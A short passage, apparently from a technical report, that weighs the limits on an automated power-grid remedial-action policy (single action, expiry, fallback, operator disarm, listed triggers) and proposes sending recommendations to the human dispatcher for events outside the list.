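| One action before re-arming | Taking a first step that helps only if a second follows |
| Expiry | Waiting to see how a disturbance develops |
| Fallback | Tolerating an overload for more than six minutes while a slower solution takes effect |
| Logs | None, though they require storage and staff time |
| Operator disarm | Continuing to act when the dispatcher wrongly distrusts it |

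The size cap matters little in a zone where 40 MW is usually enough. The limit of one action may cause a more serious loss, as the tests by Dogoulis and Cordy suggested. Engineers could recover some of that loss by adding useful two-step combinations to the list as single actions. Each combination would add only 21 cases per snapshot, plus a check of the state between the two steps.

The restriction to listed triggers limits the policy most, because engineers cannot list events that nobody foresaw. The policy could still send the dispatcher a recommendation when an unlisted event occurred, or when it found a better action outside the list. The dispatcher could simulate the proposal before deciding, if the overload left enough time.
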